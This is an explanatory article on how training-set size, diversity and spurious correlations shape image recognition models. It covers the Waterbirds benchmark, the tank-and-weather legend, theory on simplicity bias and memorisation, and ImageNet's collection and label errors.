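# Building Training Sets for Recognition Models: Size, Diversity and Shortcuts

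## How a recognition model learns from a training set

A recognition model is a program that identifies what is in an image or a sound recording, such as the species in a wildlife photograph, the disease in a chest X-ray, or the person in a portrait. To build one, developers collect examples that people have already labeled, called the training set. An algorithm then adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes the recognition rules by hand. Much of what the model later gets right or wrong depends on the training set.

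Training can produce any rule that reproduces the labels, even one unrelated to what the labels mean. If every photograph of a cow shows grass, a model may learn to identify cows by detecting grass, which fails when a cow is photographed somewhere else. Researchers discuss this weakness under several names, including dataset bias, shortcut learning and spurious correlation.

### Ordinary training

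Each item in a training set pairs an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, with a label y, such as "waterbird". A classifier is a function f that turns x into a probability for each possible label. In a neural network, f contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. A loss ℓ measures how badly the classifier's output fits the right label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

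Training usually starts from random parameters. The algorithm runs a small batch of examples through the network, works out for each parameter which direction of change would lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. What it tries to lower is the average loss over all n examples:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

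Training runs the classifier on every training example, scores how wrong it is on each, and searches for the parameters that make the mean score as small as possible. This is called empirical risk minimisation or, more plainly, "ordinary training". The formula does not specify which part of the picture the answer should rest on, and the network receives only photographs and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

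Most image networks have two parts. The encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small classifier predicts the label from that list. The same encoder can work with both a bird classifier and a car classifier, so a team with 300 photographs of rare beetles will often take an encoder already trained on a large general collection and adjust it using those photographs. The initial training is called pretraining, and the adjustment is called fine-tuning.

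### Core features and shortcuts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the field's terms with the task of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A core feature is part of what the label means, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training set but is not part of its meaning, such as water behind the bird. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on, as when a network calls a sparrow a waterbird because it is flying over a lake. A model may ignore many of the spurious features in its training set, and those are not shortcuts for that model. Which features are core also depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that for someone sorting photographs by habitat, the water is the core feature and the bird is a distraction.

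A confounder is a factor in how the data was collected that is correlated with both the label and the appearance of the input. For example, if one hospital admits sicker patients and also uses an unusual scanner, the hospital is a confounder, because images from that scanner look different and are more likely to come from sicker patients.

Researchers call the same phenomenon "Clever Hans" after a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. It answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

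To measure how much a shortcut costs, one divides the examples into groups. A group is all examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so waterbirds on land are one group out of four. The average loss is then a weighted sum, in which each group's own loss L_g counts in proportion to its share p_g of the training set. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, set it beside the loss of whichever group does worst:

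$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g} p_g\, L_g \qquad\qquad L_{\text{wg}} = \max_{g}\, L_g$$

If waterbirds on land make up 1 per cent of the photographs, they carry only 1 per cent of the weight in the average loss. A model that uses only the background can therefore score well overall while misclassifying nearly all of them. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, exposes this failure. If a model is right on 60 per cent of waterbirds on land and on more than that in every other group, its worst-group accuracy is 60 per cent, whatever its average accuracy.

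Medical studies more often report the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a model with an AUC of 0.9 is given random pairs of one ill and one healthy person, it scores the ill person higher in nine out of ten pairs.

A network may classify a bird by the water behind it, a spurious feature, instead of by the bird itself, the core feature. One reason is that ordinary training tends to pick up the spurious feature when it is easier to learn. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the average loss, which does not distinguish between the two. However, Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which networks took shortcuts that were no easier to learn. They add that the core feature can be the noisier of the two, for example when a bird is half hidden in reeds but the lake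 fills the frame. Very large networks can also use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the few that contradict it.

### Three faults of a training set

Developers normally run a held-out test, in which they set part of the collection aside before training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. An external test uses examples that other people collected elsewhere or with other equipment. It is especially important in medicine, where hospitals differ in both patients and machines. How informative each test is depends on what is wrong with the training set.

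The simplest problem with a training set is too few examples. A network with millions of parameters can fit a hundred photographs by memorizing the label of each one. Testing on held-out photographs reveals this immediately, because accuracy is near perfect on the training photographs and poor on the held-out ones. Adding more data of the same kind fixes this.

In a small training set, irrelevant properties can match the labels by chance. Consider a set of ten photographs, five with a tank and five without, and a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no properties, such as a bent twig at the left edge or a bright patch in one corner. If each property is equally likely to be present or absent in each photograph, independently of the others, it has a 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512, chance of matching the labels perfectly or being their exact opposite, so about two of the thousand will do so. With forty photographs,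 the expected number drops to about two billionths. More data of the same kind therefore removes correlations that arose by chance, but not those caused by how the photographs were taken.

A training set can also cover too narrow a range. If all the bird photographs come from one reserve in June, ten thousand more from the same reserve and month will make the model better at recognizing birds there in June. The held-out photographs were also taken in June, so the score on them is accurate for that month but doesn't measure how well the model would do in December. Only photographs from other months and places help, and only an external test shows that they are missing.

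The worst of the three problems is a spurious feature correlated with the label, because collecting more data of the same kind does not fix it. Suppose nearly every waterbird in the collection is photographed on water. The model can then identify most waterbirds by the water, and adding similar photographs only reinforces this shortcut. A held-out test does not reveal the problem, because a random split puts the same correlation in both parts, so the shortcut also works on the test photographs. The held-out part includes the few waterbirds on land, but they have little effect on the average accuracy. Measuring their accuracy separately requires a record of each photograph's background, which people usually make only if they already suspect the shortcut.

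The problem is harder when a spurious attribute and a label always occur together. Ye and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation assumes that the attribute appears under more than one label, and Steinmann and colleagues object that this excludes such cases. The objection matters in practice. If every waterbird in a collection is on water and every landbird is on land, a model that detects water can fit the labels as well as one that detects the birds, and there are no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water with which to measure worst-group accuracy.

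Even an external test gives only partial protection. Photographers in another country also find their ducks on ponds.

### How spurious features get in

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. The second kind can arise in several ways, and Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gathers real cases, some second-hand, that show how ordinary the causes are.

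- A different source for each class. Two researchers claimed in 2016 to infer criminality from standardised identity portraits. They later acknowledged that the criminals' pictures were government-issued, while most of the others came from the websites of law firms, estate agents and the like. Nobody has shown that their network used the difference, but the difference was there to use.
- Equipment and place of recording. In a competition to sort photographs of caught fish by species, one entrant's network succeeded almost immediately and then failed on the organisers' validation set. The boat that a photograph came from was enough to predict the fish.
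- Annotators' habits. Hospitals specialise in different injuries and mark their X-rays in different ways. One engineer reported a diagnostic network that used the markings to identify the hospital.
- Later processing. A researcher training a network to colour drawings had made his grey inputs by converting colour pictures automatically. He concluded that the conversion formula left so few possible colours behind each shade of grey that the network could work backwards to the original, which it could not do with an artist's greys.
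- Real co-occurrence. Waterbirds do spend their time on water, and the collectors have done nothing wrong.

The remedy depends on where the tie came from. If the way the images were collected introduced it, better collection can remove it. But even a perfectly random sample of the world's ducks would show most of them in or near water, so someone has to look for ducks that aren't. A few ties are deliberate. An attacker may plant one to sabotage a model, and researchers build them into test collections to see which training methods withstand them.

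### The network that learned the weather

For decades, teachers have illustrated all this with one story. In the version told in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), the US Army wanted an early neural network to find tanks half hidden among trees. The researchers photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks, trained a network to tell the two sets apart, and found that it also correctly sorted photographs held out of training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on these. Someone finally noticed that the original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the empty ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to distinguish a wood with shadows from one without them.

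The story is a very good illustration because it is easy to explain and shows a model passing a held-out test before a fresh set of photographs shows which rule it learned. However, it may not have happened.

In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman looked for the story's source and found another well-known version with the weather reversed, so that the tanks are under cloud. He also noticed that the 1992 article introduces the story as a "legend", and that a book Hubert Dreyfus published the same year repeats it almost word for word without that qualification. Neither the article nor the book cites a source for the story.

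Branwen collected about two dozen tellings, which differ in almost every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The pictures show American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood dummies, in forest or in desert. The network tells the photographs apart by cloud, by the angle of the shadows because the army drove its tanks only in the morning, or, in the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, by differences in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, when the Pentagon runs its own test, or in front of an audience of officers. One man recalls hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The tellings also differ on the fault. In some the network fails on the held-out photographs, which would point to too few examples, and in others it fails only on photographs from a new source, which points to a tied feature.

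*Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a real project at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania, which built a two-level statistical classifier to find targets in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it found tanks well enough for the Army agency funding it to classify the final reports, and that the promised money then went to a rival optical method. Neither the paper nor his recollection mentions a failure. Branwen adds that the project reduced its photographs to black-and-white outlines by a step that discards overall brightness, and he concludes that it could not have failed in the way the story describes. That conclusion is a little too strong, because discarding brightness rules out a network that merely measures light, but not one that detects the outlines of shadows, as in the Dreyfus version. Branwen's better argument is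 that the photographs seem to have similar lighting.

The tank story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, reproduced in the comments on the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he wrote that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker describe training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and suggested that the picture with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He doesn't mention a reply or any later check in the email.

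Branwen supposes that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, that listeners repeated the suggestion until it was taken as a finding, and that nobody contradicted them because the Army had classified the results. Later tellers added the missing details, and the Dreyfus version then established the story in print. The link to Kanal and Randall is conjecture, and Kanal's own account counts against it. He stressed that his team had calculated its weights statistically instead of training the network step by step, which is not what Fredkin remembered hearing. The rest of the case that the story is a legend does not depend on this link. Every citation Branwen followed ended at a recent retelling, the story has a moral and borrowed authority like an urban legend, and no participant has come forward in half a century.

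Branwen wants people to stop telling the story, even as a parable. He argues that a myth can't show how common or serious the problem is, and that people who build tools for finding shortcuts need real cases to test them on. The story also makes networks look like toys whose failures are comic and easy to spot. He also thinks it exaggerates the danger, since developers now routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from pretrained encoders. When Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros moved a car classifier from one public collection to another in 2011, its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent, and Branwen finds it reassuring that it did not fall to zero. He argues that if the problem were grave, people could point to plenty of deployed systems that it had ruined. This inference is weak, because a system's owners have little reason to look for a shortcut when the model passes the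 held-out test.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. Because the vials were kept in boxes sorted by class, the students photographed one class at a time, and the alcohol formed different bubbles on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well. Then a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised always randomising the order of the work, even when there is no known problem to guard against.

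## Waterbirds: a training set with a deliberate shortcut

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs made to study shortcuts. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that the background matched the label in 95 per cent of the training images. Because they added the spurious feature themselves, they knew which images contradicted it and could measure how much accuracy a model lost by relying on it.

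### Construction and group sizes

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, a public collection that records the species in each photograph and includes a mask of the pixels the bird covers. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (gulls, pelicans, puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Oceans and natural lakes served as water, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds went onto water and 95 per cent of the landbirds onto land, which gives four groups:

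| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the validation and test sets, by contrast, half of each kind of bird appears on each background. With the training set's proportions, a test set this small would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them.

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0 per cent. It gets the other 240 wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. On the balanced test set it is right half the time. On an ordinary held-out test set, with the same mix of images as the training set, it would also score about 95 per cent, well above the 77 per cent for always answering "landbird".

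### What ordinary training learned

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard pretrained image network, using ordinary training. When they averaged its test accuracy, they weighted each of the four groups by its share of the training set, so the average can be compared with the background rule's 95 per cent.

| | Average accuracy, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
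| Background rule | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network after 1 pass through the training set | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Network after 300 passes | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |

After one pass the network behaved almost exactly like the background rule. If the worst group was the waterbirds on land, 7.1 per cent of it is 4 images out of 56. After 300 passes the network labelled every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but still misclassified 40 per cent of new images in its worst group. It had clearly learned something about birds, or its accuracy on that group would have stayed near zero. But its average accuracy was only 2.3 points higher than that of the background rule, which ignores the birds.

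### A worked example

A model with two inputs is enough to show why the background comes first. Let b be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let c be +0.2 for a waterbird and −0.2 for a landbird. The bird signal c is always right but faint, and the background signal b is strong but right only 95 per cent of the time. The model computes a score and turns it into a probability:

$$s = w_b\,b + w_c\,c, \qquad P(\text{waterbird}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

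Both weights start at zero. For each photograph, define the error e as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right label. With the cross-entropy loss and a step size of 1, each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_b = 0.95\,e_{\text{maj}} - 0.05\,e_{\text{min}}, \qquad \Delta w_c = 0.2\,(0.95\,e_{\text{maj}} + 0.05\,e_{\text{min}})$$

where "maj" stands for photographs whose background agrees with the label and "min" for the exceptions.

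1. At the start every error is 0.5. The background weight grows by 0.45 and the bird weight by 0.10.
2. After ten steps the background weight is about 1.92 and the bird weight 0.53. The error on the majority has fallen to 0.12, while the error on the exceptions has risen to 0.86, so the model gives a waterbird on land only a 14 per cent chance of being a waterbird.
3. The bird weight now grows by only 0.031 per step, less than a third of its initial rate. The majority photographs, which would teach the bird signal just as well as the exceptions would, have almost stopped contributing because the model already gets them right.

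If the bird weight stayed at zero, the background weight would level off at ln 19, or about 2.94, where the pushes from the majority and the exceptions cancel. The push on the bird weight would then be 0.019, about a fifth of its starting value. But it never reaches zero, and after nearly 600 steps this model classifies waterbirds on land correctly.

A large network can memorise the exceptions before it learns to use the bird well, for example by tying the label to one particular branch or patch of foam. Once it labels all 240 correctly and confidently, every error is close to zero, so further training barely changes the weights and the network's use of the bird hardly improves. The memorised details don't help it classify new photographs. This fits the table above, where the worst group reached 100 per cent in training and 60 per cent on the test.

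*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) states the starting condition in general form. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, the spurious feature is the faster to be learned at first when

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

In the worked example, this inequality is 1 × 0.9 > 0.2. The proof covers only the early stages of training, on simplified data, and assumes a network whose weights change so little that it behaves almost like a linear model. Yang, Gan and colleagues (*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, 2023) reach a similar result in terms of noise. Early in training, the output of their two-layer network depends almost entirely on the spurious feature if that feature is much less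 noisy, relative to its signal, than the core feature. This holds even when the core feature predicts the label better.

### Simple features and available features

In the worked example, the model relies more on the background because its signal is stronger. Networks also tend to rely on features that need a simpler rule, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that splits the classes at one threshold needs one piece, while one along which the classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

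They then built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. In one, each image showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label almost perfectly, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy. Yet four standard image networks trained on the combined images used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images did not change the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

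In a more worrying experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature that could predict the label at most 95 per cent of the time, and many seven-band features that each predicted it every time. The networks scored about 95 per cent on the test and used none of the perfect features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the others and reached 100 per cent. Here the shortcut lowered accuracy even on data from the same source as the training set.

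Shah and colleagues' theorem is narrower than their experiments. It covers a network with one hidden layer, trained for a small number of steps on data with one single-threshold feature, one three-band feature and noise in the remaining features. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the weights on the three-band feature barely move from their random starting values. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to natural images, which would also require the spurious features in real collections to be the simple ones. That is plausible for a lake behind a gull, but it can't be checked by the paper's measure of simplicity, because nobody can count the straight pieces needed to separate images with a lake from those without one.

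Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how well it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A single measure of "strength" mixes up the two. In the worked example, the bird is more predictive (100 against 95 per cent) and the background is more available (1 against 0.2). In the paper's synthetic data, the experimenter first sets the predictivity of two hidden features, then sets their availability separately when embedding them in the input. The paper builds on an earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen with pairs of equally predictive image features. In that experiment, models usually favoured the feature that a linear classifier could best read from the untrained network, so predictivity alone cannot explain the choice.

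In practice, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose with this correlation.

### The order of learning in a two-layer network

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a network with two layers of weights, trained together by minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss. Many other theoretical results on shortcuts rely on simplifying the network until it is nearly linear, or on training its layers one at a time.

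Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a function known as XOR. Neither number says anything about the label without the other, which makes this core feature hard to learn. The third number is the spurious feature, and it equals the label except in a minority share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. Training goes through three phases:

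1. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight on the spurious feature and an outgoing weight to the answer. In a very short opening phase these two weights come to have the same sign, which means that the unit now pushes the answer the way the spurious feature points.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The core weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but the fixed amount added to them at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply the third number.
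3. For most of the training run, the network is already confident about the majority. Its errors there are tiny, and the growth of the core weights shrinks exponentially as that confidence increases. This is the third step of the worked example again, now in a non-linear network.

By the theorem, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority and 0 on the minority as d grows, even with about as many training examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when no shortcut is present. Every batch consists of fresh examples, so memorisation plays no part in the shortcut's dominance.

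The result depends on the minority share shrinking towards zero, faster than 1/log d. A fixed share, like the 5 per cent in Waterbirds, falls outside the theorem. For that case LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations with d = 100, in which the network does eventually learn XOR if the minority is large enough, and an idealised calculation for a single hidden unit. In that calculation the core weight starts very small and grows at the rate

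$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

until it overtakes the spurious one. The rate is 0.28 for a minority of 5 per cent and 0.09 for a minority of 1 per cent, so with a fifth as many exceptions the wait is about three times as long. The logarithm in the formula is the same ln 19 at which the background weight levelled off above.

Even when the simulated network learned XOR, it kept the shortcut, with some hidden units devoted to XOR and others to the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had reported the same split in small networks. Last-layer retraining, which a later section compares with other remedies, relies on the core feature being present in the network in this way.

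### Exceptions, memorisation and model size

If memorising the exceptions is part of the problem, larger networks should do worse on them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds. They trained a simple classifier on top of a fixed pretrained encoder and varied the classifier's size from 1 to 10,000 random features. Larger classifiers did worse on the exceptions, but only when each image's loss was divided by its group's share of the training set. This weighting makes all four groups count equally, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

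With this reweighted loss, a small classifier with 90 features did best, misclassifying 26.6 per cent of its worst group. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4 per cent. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was about 44 per cent whatever the size, while the average error kept improving as the classifier grew. The popular claim that bigger models make shortcuts worse therefore holds on Waterbirds only with reweighting, because large models lose the benefit that reweighting gives a small one.

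Sagawa and colleagues propose that, among all the ways to fit the training set perfectly, training tends towards one that memorises as few examples as possible. In Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 exceptions. A model that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is too small, blurred or hidden to recognise. If that is one image in ten, it has 480 to memorise, so relying on the background leaves fewer images to memorise. A small model can't memorise much either way, and the reweighted loss penalises errors on the exceptions heavily, so it does better by relying on the bird.

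They prove a version of this for a linear model with extra noise inputs that it can use to memorise examples. The proof requires a spurious feature with very little noise, a noisier core feature and a majority of at least 2,000 examples in 2,001, which is far more lopsided than Waterbirds. Under these conditions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. In their simulations, a 90 per cent majority was enough to make large models worse, and the harm disappeared when the groups were equal in size. They acknowledge that their account assumes the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, and that models may rely on real shortcuts for other reasons, such as simplicity.

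The same counting suggests how more data can help. Ten times as many photographs with the same 5 per cent of exceptions would contain 2,400 exceptions, and at some point learning what a waterbird looks like takes less capacity than memorising them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression, where a more complex rule is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the extra length of the rule. Their theory predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks on a partly synthetic benchmark did so. The rule that more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut may therefore fail when the data includes exceptions. The theory also predicts that in some cases a larger set makes it worthwhile to learn a complex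 cue that is itself unreliable.

### Shortcuts when the core feature is sufficient

One could object that these explanations all justify relying on the background, either because the core feature is noisy and the background adds real information, or because the core feature is more complicated than the background. The first justification is valid within limits. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regularised linear regression, relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on data like the training set.

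Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked what happens when neither excuse is available. They restricted themselves to tasks that meet five conditions:

- The core feature determines the label perfectly.
- Its distribution is the same in training and in use.
- Given the label, the spurious feature is independent of the core feature.
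- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, like green or yellow for a background.
- The model receives the two features as separate inputs.

In one such task, a linear classifier had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an extra input that matched the class more often than not. The digits alone were enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes. When Nagarajan and colleagues reversed the extra input at test time, accuracy fell steadily as the correlation between that input and the class in the training set increased.

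A classifier trained indefinitely by gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In the two-input example above, the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the background, so the failure needs another explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to two kinds of skew that a spurious correlation creates in the data. A geometric skew makes even the max-margin classifier use the spurious feature. A statistical skew affects training that stops after a finite time, as in the worked example's 600 steps. They prove that linear classifiers on these tasks do not use the spurious feature if neither skew is present. For deeper networks, they have experiments on small image sets but no proof.

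Perfecting the core feature is therefore not enough to prevent a shortcut. Even if a collector discarded every photograph in which the bird is hard to see, a model trained in the ordinary way might still learn to rely on the water in the background.

### What an artificial set can establish

Waterbirds images are composites, so an experimenter can change one part of an image and measure the effect. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* made the birds 40 per cent smaller so that models would be more likely to rely on the background, and left the labels unchanged. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to choose a good subset of a training set, used the known groups to test whether its gains came from balancing the groups or from the choice of images within them. A random subset reached a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 per cent, and drawing the same number of images from each of the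 four groups raised this to 63.7 per cent. Choosing difficult images while keeping the groups equal lowered it to 52.2 per cent, so the choice of images within a group mattered about as much as the balance between groups. Running this comparison on a natural collection would require labelling every background first.

Waterbirds does not measure how common or how strong such shortcuts are in real data. Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95 per cent figure, and the link between ducks and water may be weaker or stronger in real photographs. The set is also a poor test of methods for finding unknown shortcuts, because everyone who uses it already knows what the shortcut is. Its single shortcut, with two values, is much simpler than a hospital's mixture of scanners, markings and patients. Steinmann and colleagues call for work on more complex shortcuts, on tasks other than classification and on data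 other than images.

Much of the theory has the same limitation. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier studies demonstrated simplicity bias on partly synthetic images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". The features are obvious in a composite of a digit and a car, but in an ordinary photograph it is unclear where a bird's shape ends and its setting begins.

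The balanced validation set also gives developers an advantage they would rarely have in practice. They use it to choose settings such as when to stop training, and half of its images contradict the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a typical project would split its validation set off from the skewed training data. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training images would contain about 11 waterbirds on land, so one more mistake among them would change the measured accuracy for this group by 9 points.

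## ImageNet: collecting and labelling a million photographs

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs from the web, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. A subset of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories became the standard training set for image recognition after 2012. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds had been pretrained on this subset. Unlike Waterbirds, ImageNet has no deliberate shortcut, so researchers had to look for its spurious features by collecting new photographs or altering old ones.

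### From dictionary entries to labelled photographs

*ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database* (2009), by Deng, Dong and colleagues, describes how they collected and labelled the images. The collection then had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories.

1. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific, so that "husky" sits under "dog". It has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 photographs for each.
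2. For candidates, they entered each group's words into several image search engines. Engines cap the number of results, so the team also added words from the parent category ("whippet" became "whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.
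3. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a batch of candidates with the category's definition and marked every image that contained the object. The instructions told them to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.
4. The number of votes needed depended on the category, because people agree about cats much more readily than about Burmese cats. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a random sample of images. From those votes the team estimated how likely an image was to be right given any combination of yes and no answers. Each remaining image then collected votes until that probability passed a fixed threshold.

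Deng and colleagues had 80 categories checked independently and found that, on average, 99.7 per cent of the accepted images were correct. They also tried to measure variety by averaging all the images in a category, pixel by pixel, and compressing the result. Varied photographs average to a grey blur, which makes a smaller file than the visible outline left when every photograph shows the object in the same pose and place. By this measure ImageNet was more varied than Caltech 101, an earlier collection.

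The ImageNet subset used in an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017 has 1,000 categories, about 120 of which are dog breeds. It contains 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per category, with 50,000 more for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers collected the validation and test images in the same way as the training images, so a high score shows only that a model can classify new images collected that way.

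### What the procedure favoured

Search engines of that period found pictures mainly through the text around them. A photograph with "teapot" written beside it usually shows a large teapot near the middle, and a teapot in the background of a kitchen photograph is rarely mentioned. The vote then removed many of the remaining awkward pictures, because an image that half the workers could not recognise did not reach the threshold. ImageNet therefore has many kinds of object and many photographers, but relatively few of the dull, cluttered or badly angled views that a camera in a house would record.

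The photographers were also concentrated in a few countries. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) estimated that about 45 per cent of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, 2 per cent from India and 1 per cent from China. Searching in Chinese evidently did little to change this.

Collecting pictures from many strangers helps protect against a shortcut in which a network identifies the subject from seemingly blank background. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, review tests in which a network sees only a small patch of such background from each picture. On Yale Faces B, a set of portraits taken under controlled conditions, a network shown only corners that contained no face named the right person about 88 per cent of the time, against 3.6 per cent by chance. Erukude and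 colleagues report that this effect is much stronger in collections photographed in a controlled setting than in those gathered online. It still occurs in online collections, and ImageNet's JPEG compression leaves traces of its own.

### Label errors and the wording of the question

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6 per cent of the 50,000 validation labels are wrong. They trained a model, listed the 5,440 images on which it confidently disagreed with the label, and asked five workers about each one. The workers could choose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither, and they confirmed a problem in 2,916 cases. Since nobody reviewed the other 44,560 images, the true figure could be higher.

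Six per cent is far higher than the 0.3 per cent found in the original check, partly because the two teams asked different questions. A worker in 2009 had to say whether a picture contained, for example, a desk. If a desk was visible under a computer, "yes" was correct, and the picture went into the desk category even though most people would have called it a picture of a computer.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues tested how much this matters in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). They collected several plausible labels for each of 10,000 validation images, partly from the predictions of existing models, and asked workers about each label separately, much as the ImageNet team had. For nearly 40 per cent of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Workers will accept both "rifle" and "assault rifle" for the same picture, and the official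 label comes from the search query used to find it.

In a further task, workers saw all the accepted labels together, marked the objects present and chose the main one. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from several ImageNet categories, and models were about 10 points less accurate on these. The official label often named something other than the main object. A model can still score well on such images by learning a shortcut from the labelling process, for instance that a picture with a desk and a computer more often came from a search for desks. This shortcut also raises accuracy on a validation set collected in the same way.

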